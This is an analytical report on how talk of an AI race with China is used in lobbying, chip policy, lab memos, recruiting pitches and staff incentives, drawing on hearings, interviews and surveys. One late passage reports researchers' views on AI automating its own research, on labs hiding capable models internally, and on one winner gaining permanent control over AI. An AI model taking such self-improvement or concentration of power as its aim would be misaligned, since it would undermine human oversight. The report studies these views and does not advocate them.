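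Sam Altman went much further that year, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer. He warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". But his fellow founders Musk and Brockman expressed similar fears about China to each other in private emails that year, so even if Altman was making a sales pitch, his colleagues may have believed it.

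Mark Zuckerberg cited competition from China to argue against regulation. In 2018 he testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had been trying to win over the Chinese government. He was still making the argument in August 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him praising "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Neither statement requires a winner-take-all belief, since a company can fall behind its competitors without losing everything.

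Defence contractors made the military case for competing with China on AI. Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Alex Karp of Palantir said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia would. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Scale won a $249 million defence contract, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Both companies had an obvious motive, but the Pentagon needed little persuading, since Mark Esper, then defence secretary, had asked tech companies for help against China in 2019.

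In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI told Congress that China's "plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from industry. It asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, closer ties with commercial suppliers and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them.

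Around this time, officials' concern about China became a winner-take-all belief. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo writes that in 2021 and 2022, a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI turned into a worry that China might get to AGI first and gain "unspecified advantages". Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, the idea became popular in Washington that AGI was imminent, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first a decisive strategic advantage.

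Many of the people who spread these ideas were not selling anything to the Pentagon. Transformer names Amodei, Schmidt's think tank, CSET and the research organisation RAND among the main influences. Open Philanthropy, which focuses on global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and RAND. Jason Matheny, one of several people whom WIRED linked to the chip controls, had researched existential risk at Oxford. So the strongest version of the belief reached the White House partly through people who feared the technology. CSET researchers warned that race framing could undermine cooperation on safety, but several people who had worked at CSET helped establish the controls.

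### Using China to argue against regulation

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often appealed to national rivalry. Several senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. Speakers presented China both as the rival that would benefit if America regulated and as an example of what regulation looks like, as when one cautioned against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". The senators may have been influenced by the witnesses, but the order in which they spoke is weak evidence of this, because most senators at a hearing speak after the witnesses whether or not they arrived with the idea.

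In 2024, opponents of California's SB 1047 argued that it would help China. The bill was the first in the United States that would have required companies to safety-test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that urged Californians to contact their legislators because the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Its co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance", which comes close to a complete winner-take-all belief.

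In January 2025, the day after Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration, Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." A code below it linked to a five-point plan.

OpenAI sent the White House its proposals for an AI Action Plan that March. The submission mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to support every proposal, including faster construction of data centres and more government use of AI. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri also quotes Google's milder submission, which described a "global AI competition" and said that policy would determine its outcome. OpenAI was writing for an administration that already treated AI safeguards as threats to American leadership, so its repeated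 mentions of China are good evidence of what it thought would persuade that administration.

In May 2025 the Senate held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race", which UTS (2025) counted among three signs of a more dangerous phase in the rivalry. That month the House voted for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but the ban did not become law. A tech lobbyist quoted by Lawfare argued that "a fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down" in the race with China. The American Edge Project, which Meta funds, ran television and Facebook ads with a similar message. In August, Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

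The argument has also been used outside debates about AI safety. AI Now Institute, which studies the power of tech companies, found industry and national-security figures citing the race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules.

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that deregulation makes a country safer only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules are really slowing companies down, and the lead adds more to security than the missing safeguards would. He thinks all three assumptions are wrong. Against the first, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. This seriously weakens the case that deregulation would bring permanent safety, but a lobbyist could answer that with a gap that small, any delay might let China take the lead.

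China's own rules are better evidence against that lobbyist's argument. According to Asia Society, China's AI industry is among the most heavily regulated in the world, and its government reviews models before their public release. Chinese companies have still stayed within months of American ones. This shows that a country can review models before release and still make rapid progress, though it doesn't prove that SB 1047 would have been cheap to follow.

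### One race, opposite policies on chips

Anthropic and Nvidia both want the United States to stay ahead of China. Anthropic wants tighter limits on the chips China can buy, and Amodei has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia, which makes the chips, calls export controls "misguided" and argues that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world". An industry council whose members include Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed stronger controls.

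The two companies have different ideas of what winning would mean. One idea is to reach AGI first by having more computing power, in which case selling chips to China shortens the American lead. The other is to have the rest of the world build on American technology, which makes withholding chips from China a mistake because it creates customers for Huawei. David Sacks took the second view while he was Trump's AI adviser, saying that America wins when "the world runs on the American technology stack". R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* makes a related argument, blaming poorly communicated export controls for other countries' efforts to replace American suppliers with local ones.

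Each company's position also suits its business. Nvidia earns money from chip sales, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that would use the chips. Both companies may be sincere, but talk of a race with China is a poor guide to what a company believes about AGI. Nvidia's argument, for example, is about market share and would be just as strong if a decisive strategic advantage were impossible.

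Official policy has moved towards Nvidia's view. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the consensus on restricting key technology was breaking down as American tech companies looked abroad for growth. The US administration later allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions. The Chinese government then required its companies to get approval before buying any, and Asia Society reported in 2026 that apparently none had been sold. Beijing's behaviour is hard to explain if its overriding aim is to reach AGI first.

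### Is China racing to AGI?

China's government wants to compete in AI. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country should "secure a competitive edge in AI", according to an official summary quoted in *Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025). American companies also have real rivals in China, and the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said that they, too, want to build AGI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI in both attack and defence. Chan (2026) also took seriously the reports that Chinese labs had run large distillation campaigns, in which they trained models on a stronger model's outputs.

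Altman made a different claim to intelligence officials in 2017, that the Chinese state had an AGI project. Chan testified that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and public services. He said this at a committee hearing on "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge", so he wasn't telling the members what they wanted to hear.

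Chinese planning documents mostly support his view. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main blueprint for AI, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The five-year plan released in March 2026 does mention AGI, but only promises to "explore development paths" towards it. CERRE, a European policy think tank, found in 2026 that Chinese policy had been consistent since 2017, with a growing emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. At a dialogue that the Union of Concerned Scientists attended in Tokyo, a Chinese expert said there was some interest in AGI but that the idea was not driving Party policy.

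AI investment was also much smaller in China than in the United States. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. When Chan testified, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which Transformer argues any state-led AGI project would require.

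A good objection to this evidence is that Chinese labs may spend less because they can't get the chips or the capital. In a debate that IT Brief New Zealand covered, a defender of chip controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying, "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." If the chief executive is right, some Chinese companies would race harder if they could, and their modest budgets are weak evidence of what they want. Chan himself lists limited access to chips and capital, as well as Beijing's priorities, among the reasons for China's different approach.

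A shortage of chips could explain why DeepSeek trains smaller models, but not why Beijing leaves AGI out of its main AI strategy or makes its companies ask permission to buy Nvidia's chips. Protecting Chinese chipmakers better explains the permission rule. The government could have a secret AGI programme or change its policy, but on the public evidence, China is competing hard to lead in AI and its government is not racing to AGI.

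The critics sometimes go too far in the other direction. Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, titled an article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. The title draws a fair contrast between a government and some companies, but it overlooks Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. The contrast also matters less than it seems to if Chinese labs stay close behind. Chan put them several months or more behind the American leaders, while Asia Society estimated two to three months. Whatever the Chinese leadership intends, an American lab that believes second place is worth little has reason to worry about a competitor two months behind.

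### Can race framing make itself true?

Describing AI development as a race with China could do harm even if the description started out false. Officials who believe that China is racing may restrict its access to technology and speed up their own programmes. Chinese officials then see an opponent trying to dominate them and respond in kind, which seems to confirm the original belief. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), which distinguished the dangers of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. They feared that a race would encourage developers to cut corners on safety, and looked for ways of describing AI that would favour cooperation.

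In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh blamed particular people for the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance, which he wrote "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* accepts much of his argument, adding that some of these people probably believe the story while others may be exaggerating the threat. It also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

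Chips provide the best evidence for a feedback loop. Chan describes two waves of American restrictions, one against Huawei under the first Trump administration and one against advanced chips in 2022 and 2023. He says they sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and pushed leaders to make self-sufficiency a priority across the whole supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese chips had 41% of it. Chan calls the result a "Manhattan Project-like" programme. It resembles the project that Altman described in 2017, except that it makes chips, and American policy helped to accelerate it.

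China's push to build up its chip industry began before the American restrictions. In 2014 it set out to become a world leader in every major part of the industry by 2030, and its efforts go back decades further. The restrictions responded to real Chinese ambitions and slowed Chinese AI in the short term.

There is some evidence that race framing weakens the people in China who favour caution. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made life very hard for those arguing for safety guardrails in China. This is only one remark, reported by Sacks, but it describes the mechanism that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would predict. The framing may be changing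 the United States as well. CERRE judges that Washington, in the name of winning, has moved towards the Chinese model of state influence over AI.

Defenders of race framing can reply that governments would compete without any encouragement from companies. *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)* (Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach, 2026) compared official documents from the United States, China and the European Union. It found signs of an intensifying contest between the United States and China, and suggested that a desire for status may drive it. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, a literature review by He and Heeks (2025), traced the framing largely to officials and policy commentators who treat AI as a matter of security, although it also recorded the charge that the framing serves tech firms and defence contractors. People can also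 believe in the race without supporting it. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) treats the superpower race as an established fact but regards it as dangerous. He describes it as barely controlled and sees little sign of an arms control agreement.

A defender can also argue that a false alarm is the less serious mistake. It wastes money and sours relations, whereas America might lose everything if China is racing and America ignores it. This argument is persuasive to someone who already holds a winner-take-all belief and thinks racing is fairly safe, but much less so to someone who thinks a race could end with nobody controlling the technology, because then a false alarm could be the worst mistake.

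The critics argue that race talk is self-fulfilling, but also that China is still not racing to AGI after nine years of it. If both claims are true, race talk works slowly or affects other things, such as chips. The cautious line about AGI in the 2026 five-year plan might be an early sign that Beijing is changing its mind, or it might be a routine mention of a fashionable technology. Race framing has not made talks impossible either. Transformer noted reports in 2026 that the two governments were considering official discussions on AI, and Axios reported in September that they had agreed to hold a dialogue. The evidence supports the more modest claim that race framing has made cooperation harder and sped up China's chip programme, but it does not show that the framing has created a Chinese race to AGI.

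### Whose beliefs the documents record

Almost everyone who speaks in these documents is an executive, a lobbyist or a politician. CSET's second study found the same pattern in the press, where articles using the four frames mentioned political leaders and tech chief executives most, well ahead of academics and computer scientists. Journalists were mostly recording the views of people who had an interest in winning budgets or avoiding regulation.

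None of these statements shows what engineers believe. A company's submission to the White House goes out under the company's name and doesn't record employees' disagreement. An OpenAI engineer in March 2025 might have agreed with all of the company's references to China, or might not have read the document. Even people who once spoke for a lab can reject the arms-race framing. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, now directs the Cambridge project behind the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a collection of essays against that framing. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, the contributors warn that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can be self-fulfilling.

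## Recruiting pitches and messages to staff

In March 2025, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its proposals to the White House. In June 2026, *Emerging Talent*, OpenAI's page for people starting their careers, did not mention China. It invited them to join the company in "building safe, beneficial AI for everyone". Companies give officials and engineers different reasons for building AI because officials can relax rules or award contracts, and engineers can take jobs elsewhere.

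### Two memos about winning

On 26 February 2025, Google co-founder Sergey Brin wrote to hundreds of Google DeepMind employees working on Gemini, the company's main AI model. He told them that "the final race to AGI is afoot" and that Google had "all the ingredients to win this race", but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts. The New York Times first reported the memo, and The Verge's *Google's cofounder tells AI staff to stop 'building nanny products'* contains the full text.

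Brin wrote that AGI "will happen with takeoff", when AI improves itself. He expected people to do much of the work at first, and concluded that Gemini's skill at writing code mattered most. The same feedback loop supports the idea of a decisive lead, but Brin did not say what would happen to Google if another company won, and he did not mention China. He clearly saw a race with a finish line, but did not necessarily believe that second place is worth little.

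In the rest of the memo, Brin recommended about 60 hours of work a week, office attendance at least every weekday, simple methods and faster tools. None of his nine headings is about safety, and under the last he complained of "nanny products" that were "overrun with filters and punts". The Verge's reporter thought he seemed to be pushing for the removal of Gemini's guardrails. He may have meant something narrower, since refusing harmless questions makes a chatbot worse, and fixing that does not require anyone to skip a test for dangerous capabilities. Even so, he listed looser filters among the ways to win a race and did not say which filters to keep. Brin's only formal role was a seat on Google's board, so the memo is weak evidence of what Demis Hassabis, who runs the lab, wanted.

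According to TechRadar, Brin wrote in a leaked 2026 memo that Gemini was behind Anthropic's Claude at coding and that Google must "urgently bridge the gap". He considered coding the most important skill, and he still thought Google could catch up.

On 30 June 2025, Mark Zuckerberg sent Meta's staff a memo announcing a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta was trying to catch up because its latest models had disappointed and it had not yet released one that could reason at length. Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and that he would do "what it takes for Meta to lead the way". He put Alexandr Wang in charge, five months after Wang's previous company, Scale AI, had advertised that America must win the "AI War". The memo, which Fortune (2025) published in full, does not mention China or safety.

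Zuckerberg's plan fits a winner-take-all belief only in part. He hoped to reach the frontier "in the next year or so", and Meta planned to spend $64–72 billion that year, mostly on data centres. That spending would make sense to someone who thought a late entrant could still make money, but someone who thought the leader was about to pull away for good would spend that much only if they expected to overtake it first. Zuckerberg also promised "personal superintelligence for everyone", which fits poorly with the idea that only one company can win.

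Neither memo is a private admission, since anyone who writes to hundreds of technology workers can expect journalists to read the message. Meta had fired about 20 people in February for leaking.

### What the frontier labs tell applicants

The labs' careers pages are gentler than the memos. Their titles include Google DeepMind's *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*, xAI's *Build AI that advances humanity*, Meta's *Build AI for a connected world* and Anthropic's *Shape how AI meets the world*.

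Safe Superintelligence Inc. recruited with its founding notice. Ilya Sutskever, who had written to Musk in 2017 about avoiding an "AGI dictatorship", announced the new lab on 19 June 2024 with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple (Hetzner, 2024). The notice, *Superintelligence is within reach*, is about 200 words long and ends with "Join us". The founders want to improve capabilities "as fast as possible" but promise that safety will always stay ahead. Taken literally, this commits them to slow down whenever their safety work falls behind, even if other labs don't. Anyone who believed that coming second was worthless would find that promise hard to keep. But the founders don't define "ahead", so an applicant couldn't tell what would make the company slow down.

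The table compares the notice with five careers pages.

| Company and date of text | Speed or being first | National security | Safety | Science or hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 9 June 2026 | None | None | "safe, beneficial AI" | None |
| Anthropic, 30 November 2026 | "race to the top", on safety | None | "safety-first company" | "hard problems with real stakes" |
| Google DeepMind, 6 April 2026 | "the frontier of AI" | None | "safely and responsibly" | "Accelerate science" |
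| Meta, 27 July 2026 | "incredible speed" | None | "responsible AI innovation" | "pushing the boundaries of AI" |
| xAI, 4 June 2026 | "strong sense of urgency" | None | None | "understand the universe" |
| Safe Superintelligence Inc., August 2025 | "as fast as possible" | None | safety "always remains ahead" | "scientific breakthroughs" |

Several of these companies offer speed or a place at the frontier, but none tells applicants that it has to beat a rival. In its undated list of *Core values*, OpenAI rules anything that doesn't help it build AGI "out of scope" and asks for "urgency" without giving a competitor as the reason.

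Anthropic uses the word "race" for a contest in which it wants other developers to copy its safety practices. Unlike in a winner-take-all contest, Anthropic succeeds if a rival catches up on safety. This idea still gives Anthropic a reason to stay near the front in capabilities, since leading companies are more likely to copy a serious competitor than a small one.

The pitches probably leave out national security because an appeal to American power would put off some of the people the companies want to hire. Anthropic and xAI both offer to sponsor visas, and Google DeepMind has offices in London, Paris, Tokyo and Toronto. A softer version of the appeal does sometimes appear. OpenAI described its commitment to AI that reflects "democratic values, not autocratic control" in its summary of a July 2025 talk by Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had moved from safety research into recruiting.

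### Patriotic recruiting

Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the US Army, appeals to patriotism much more openly in its recruiting. In April 2025 it put up posters at bus stops at Cornell, the University of Pennsylvania and other elite campuses that read "a moment of reckoning has arrived for the West". According to *Built to Dominate*, Toscano's essay criticising the company, Palantir used the posters to accuse most tech companies of ignoring "national purpose" and to say that it builds its products "to dominate". In an advertisement for a programme that trains American workers to use its software, Palantir said the country had built the "Arsenal of Democracy", won the Cold War and then left the arsenal to rust.

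A year after the posters, Palantir published a 22-point manifesto on X, drawn from a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Fortune (2026) reported that the post had 32 million views and that one of its core arguments was that Silicon Valley owes a "moral debt" and should help defend the United States. That duty doesn't depend on who reaches AGI first, so an engineer could accept it while expecting AI to improve gradually and spread to everyone.

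The posters may also differ from what recruiters tell students in person. The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) reported that Palantir held an invitation-only event at Cornell in March 2026 and required students to show identification and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Anduril, another defence company, used humour in its campaign "Don't work at Anduril", which began on 19 February 2025 with posts on X that looked like the work of a hacker. In one, a supposed employee complained that the founder, Palmer Luckey, wanted a giant robot from the film *Pacific Rim* by Friday, according to Cyber Daily's *Anduril's new recruitment campaign looks like a hack, but it isn't* (2025). Entrepreneur's *A Defense Startup With Billions in Contracts Launched a Recruiting Campaign* describes advertisements in Boston, Atlanta and Seattle with "Don't" in mock spray paint above the company's web address. The campaign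 presented Anduril as a demanding and slightly absurd workplace to people who might enjoy one, so even a company that depends on military contracts doesn't always appeal first to patriotism when recruiting.

### Research grants as recruitment

The US Department of Defense recruits academic researchers by offering them money. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) studied the department's grant solicitations, the documents that invite researchers to propose projects. They downloaded 46,175 solicitations from the government's grants website, kept the 9,292 that came from the department, and narrowed these to 7,187 PDF documents dating from late 2007 to late 2023. They used search tools and a statistical model of topics to find documents to read closely, and interpreted the department's aims without counting how often each appeared.

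Researchers found that solicitations for "basic" research, which supposedly has no particular use in view, still directed applicants towards military uses. A 2024 fellowship asked for "blue sky" ideas but required them to relate to "long-term national security needs", and one of its stated objectives was to train students for the defence workforce. In 2016 the same fellowship's neuroscience topic included helping soldiers recover from brain injuries. In later years the topic was mostly about using the brain as a model for AI and connecting soldiers to AI systems.

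Researchers also shaped what the military asked for, since new techniques appeared in its solicitations shortly after becoming fashionable in universities. Widder and colleagues call this two-way influence "mutual enlistment". They also describe a recurring "one small problem" caveat, in which the department praises a method, admits that it doesn't yet work in realistic conditions, and treats the gap as a reason to fund more research. Before about 2020, officials mostly considered deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, unsuitable for the military, and one 2018 solicitation used the phrase "crippling fragility" to describe it. Afterwards they treated it as inevitable, although they still listed serious flaws.

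A 2020 solicitation for social scientists said of AI that "the world finds itself in a race to develop and deploy these technologies", but left open whether having AI makes a country powerful. It therefore used race framing without expressing a winner-take-all belief.

The study shows how the department presented its work to academics, but it does not track the academics who read the solicitations. A computer scientist who needs a grant can use the language of national security in a proposal without believing it. Over a long project, the researcher might come to think in those terms, particularly at a university like Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42% of its research funding from the department. Testing this would require comparing researchers who won grants with similar ones who narrowly missed out.

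### Selection or persuasion

A workplace can look the same whether its recruiting pitch attracted people who already agreed with it or persuaded people who didn't.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 engineers hold a winner-take-all belief. One company's pitch persuades 30% of the believers and 10% of the others to apply. It hires all of them, 60 believers and 80 others, so believers make up 43% of its staff. Each year 10% of the believers and 20% of the others leave. After three years, believers are 52% of those who remain, though nobody has changed their mind. A second company attracts both groups equally, so 20% of its staff start as believers, but its memos and meetings convert 40% of the rest, which also brings the share of believers to 52%.

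A survey of current staff would find the same winner-take-all beliefs at a company that mostly hires and keeps people who already hold them as at one where most staff adopt them after joining. The first company could change the mix of beliefs by advertising differently or keeping more of the doubters, while at the second, what executives told staff after they arrived would matter more.

Employers both attract people who already share their views and teach those views to recruits. Palantir's Meritocracy Fellowship, for people who have just left high school, is an unusually clear example. Palantir advertised it with the claim that "American universities have lost their way", which appeals to applicants who already think so. The course then included the questions "What is the West? Is it worth defending?" The first 22 fellows studied American history and the foundations of the West while working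 alongside full-time staff, according to Fortune (2025). Those who "excelled" could then interview for a permanent job, which let Palantir select among them again after teaching them.

Other employers ask about motives directly. The application form for Palantir's *Software Engineer, New Grad*, a job listing for defence work, includes the question "why do you want to work here?" Anthropic tells technical candidates that it will ask what motivates them. These questions help an employer choose people who share its aims, but candidates also learn from them which answers to give. Anthropic also says that about half of its technical staff had no earlier experience in machine learning. Some may have changed fields because they already worried about AI, and others may have formed their views after they arrived.

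Memos to current staff may influence who stays as well as what employees believe. Brin, for example, wrote that people who did the bare minimum were "highly demoralizing to everyone else". An employee who doubts the race and wants shorter hours could reasonably take that as a hint to leave.

None of these pages and memos records who applied, who stayed or why. A pitch shows only what an employer thinks will attract people. An employer could learn more by randomly assigning engineers to see different versions of the same advertisement and comparing the views of those who apply.

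### Pay, equity and long hours

Money gives staff a reason to want their company to win, whatever they believe about AGI. xAI's 2026 listing for a research job, *Member of Technical Staff*, offered $180,000 to $600,000 a year plus equity. Sam Altman said Meta was offering signing bonuses of up to $100 million during its 2025 recruiting drive, but he was competing with Meta for researchers, so he is not a neutral source.

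If an AI company falls from first place to second, an engineer's salary stays the same, but their shares may lose value. Someone with $2 million in shares loses $1 million if a unilateral slowdown halves the company's value. If every lab slows together and the company keeps its rank, the loss may be much smaller. Equity therefore gives staff a reason to oppose slowing alone but accept slowing together. A winner-take-all belief would lead to the same pattern, so a researcher who observes it among lab staff can't tell whether belief or money produced it.

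People's financial interests may also shape their beliefs. An engineer who would lose $1 million from a pause has a motive to find arguments against a pause convincing, and may sincerely believe them. The same motive could equally lead the engineer to conclude that the technology is safe, without believing that the winner takes all.

Anthropic matches employees' donations of equity one for one, up to 25% of an employee's grant. An employee who plans to give shares away has less selfish interest in the share price, but could still favour rapid growth for entirely generous reasons, because a higher price means more money for the causes they support.

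Long hours could also strengthen a belief in the race. Someone who works 60 hours a week instead of 40 spends most of the extra time with colleagues who are working on the same thing, and people who give up their evenings have a reason to think the hurry is necessary. But start-ups in many industries demand long hours without any theory of AGI, so a 60-hour week by itself is weak evidence of what anyone believes.

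Job changes are weak evidence of what researchers believe. Zuckerberg's memo named eleven recruits, most of whom had worked at OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Someone who thought it vital for a particular lab to reach superintelligence first would be unlikely to leave it for a competitor. In the terms of the earlier worked example, these recruits seem to have put a fairly high value on a win by another American lab. But the memo named only people who accepted Meta's offer, and those who declined may have cared much more about who wins.

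Researchers could try to separate the effects of money and belief by comparing staff who still hold shares with former staff who have sold theirs. Opposition to slowing down unilaterally should weaken after the sale if it comes mainly from money, but last if it comes from belief.

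## Interviews, fieldwork and resignations

Interviews, fieldwork and resignation statements are better evidence of what staff think than recruiting pages and memos, which record what employers want staff to believe. Some also show who convinced them.

### Forums, funders and a reading list

Shazeda Ahmed, a UCLA researcher who has also worked in China, noticed that talk of an AI arms race between the United States and China was turning into talk of an AGI arms race. She said in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* that this led her to study the AI safety movement. She started in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton.

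Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", whose members share values and ways of producing knowledge. Many of its ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and from longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. The researchers studied the community's institutions rather than the staff of any one lab. They examined its web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions, and asked how these sustain it.

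They begin with a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, decides to work on the risks of AI, and takes a job building language models. They say this approximates a real path. The student is persuaded a few years before taking the job, through a campus group and a reading list that includes *Superintelligence*, which introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage". To the company, this looks like selection because the student arrives already convinced.

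Ahmed described the path in more detail in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast. People who joined had often studied computing, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. Besides Bostrom, they read the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. Many used 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that ranks problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to help prevent an existential catastrophe, so an engineer who followed its advice might join a frontier lab out of fear of what such labs were building.

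People can belong to the network without sharing its beliefs. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she kept meeting people in effective-altruist clothing who said they liked the community but didn't agree with all its ideas. Some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, to get a term off teaching, and saw it as just another grant. People also changed their minds for reasons that had little to do with forums or funders. Ahmed said sceptics on the fringes of these communities suddenly became very concerned when ChatGPT came out.

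Ahmed has also heard members argue that even if AGI turns out badly, it would be better for it to come from the United States than from China. This is a very pessimistic version of the winner-take-all belief, applied to nations. She calls such attitudes jingoistic, so her paraphrase may be less sympathetic than what the members said. She doesn't say how many people expressed them. Tegmark, another critic of racing, described a group with similar views.

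*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) cites Ahmed's study for the warning that a community this close could end up with everyone thinking alike, and for the observation that its members rely heavily on trust and reputation. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with safety experts, found the field more divided than an outsider might guess. The interviewer asked people to reason from their own view of the world and avoid deferring to others. This is a good way to uncover disagreement, but it may hide how much they defer to each other when nobody asks them not to.

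### Conversations inside the labs

Of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed, seven worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, nine were at universities, and five worked at other companies or non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Field identified the themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted people's positions for the charts, so the counts below are rough.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. All the interviewees at frontier labs said that discussions at work about AI improving itself were regular and encouraged. One was impressed that the lab's leaders raised the worries themselves. The subject can be embarrassing at universities, where a PhD student said that anyone who brings it up risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Lab researchers mostly saw a clear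 path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

Participants explained the gap in different ways. A former lab researcher said that people inside the labs had seen progress up close and watched earlier objections turn out to be false. If so, evidence persuaded them, though managers who encourage the discussion may also have helped. Some participants at labs said instead that "deep believers" often leave academia to join. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs depend on investors and have an incentive to exaggerate. All of these explanations could be true of the same lab, and the interviews don't show how much each contributes.

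Participants cited competition as a reason both to keep models secret and to release them. In 12 interviews, they expected labs to keep models that could speed up AI research away from their rivals. In ten, they expected financial pressure to force a release. A start-up founder said that labs "want to win against each other" and need to raise another $20 billion every year, so holding a model back is expensive. A lab competing for customers has to sell its best model, but a lab that expects faster research to decide which lab wins has a reason to hide it. According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected such models to be increasingly reserved for internal use. In the more detailed breakdown, only half of the 20 who gave a clear answer expected labs to keep them internal, and a fifth expected a public release.

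The paper attributes the phrase "winner-take-all" to only one participant, a former lab researcher who feared that whoever first automated AI research would gain permanent control over AI's development. Concentration of power came up in six interviews. The interviewers asked about risks in general, not this one, so more participants may have held the belief without mentioning it.

This researcher also called red lines, limits that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crosses them, "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". That sounds like qualified approval. It fits the earlier prediction that someone with a winner-take-all belief can still favour shared limits, but it is a single case.

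Participants were divided on red lines, and concern about rivals was not the only reason. One lab researcher thought that verifying compliance would be "a nightmare", a problem that a good inspection system could solve. Another suspected that AI crossing a line such as automating research might turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Better inspection wouldn't resolve this researcher's doubt that the line marked any real danger. Almost everyone favoured some kind of transparency, such as mandatory reports on how far a lab has automated its own research.

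The list of questions included none about whether a lab should slow down alone, or whether it should if its rivals did too. The closest was an optional question about an international treaty to stop AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously. The study therefore can't show whether people who expect one winner oppose a unilateral slowdown more than a coordinated one.

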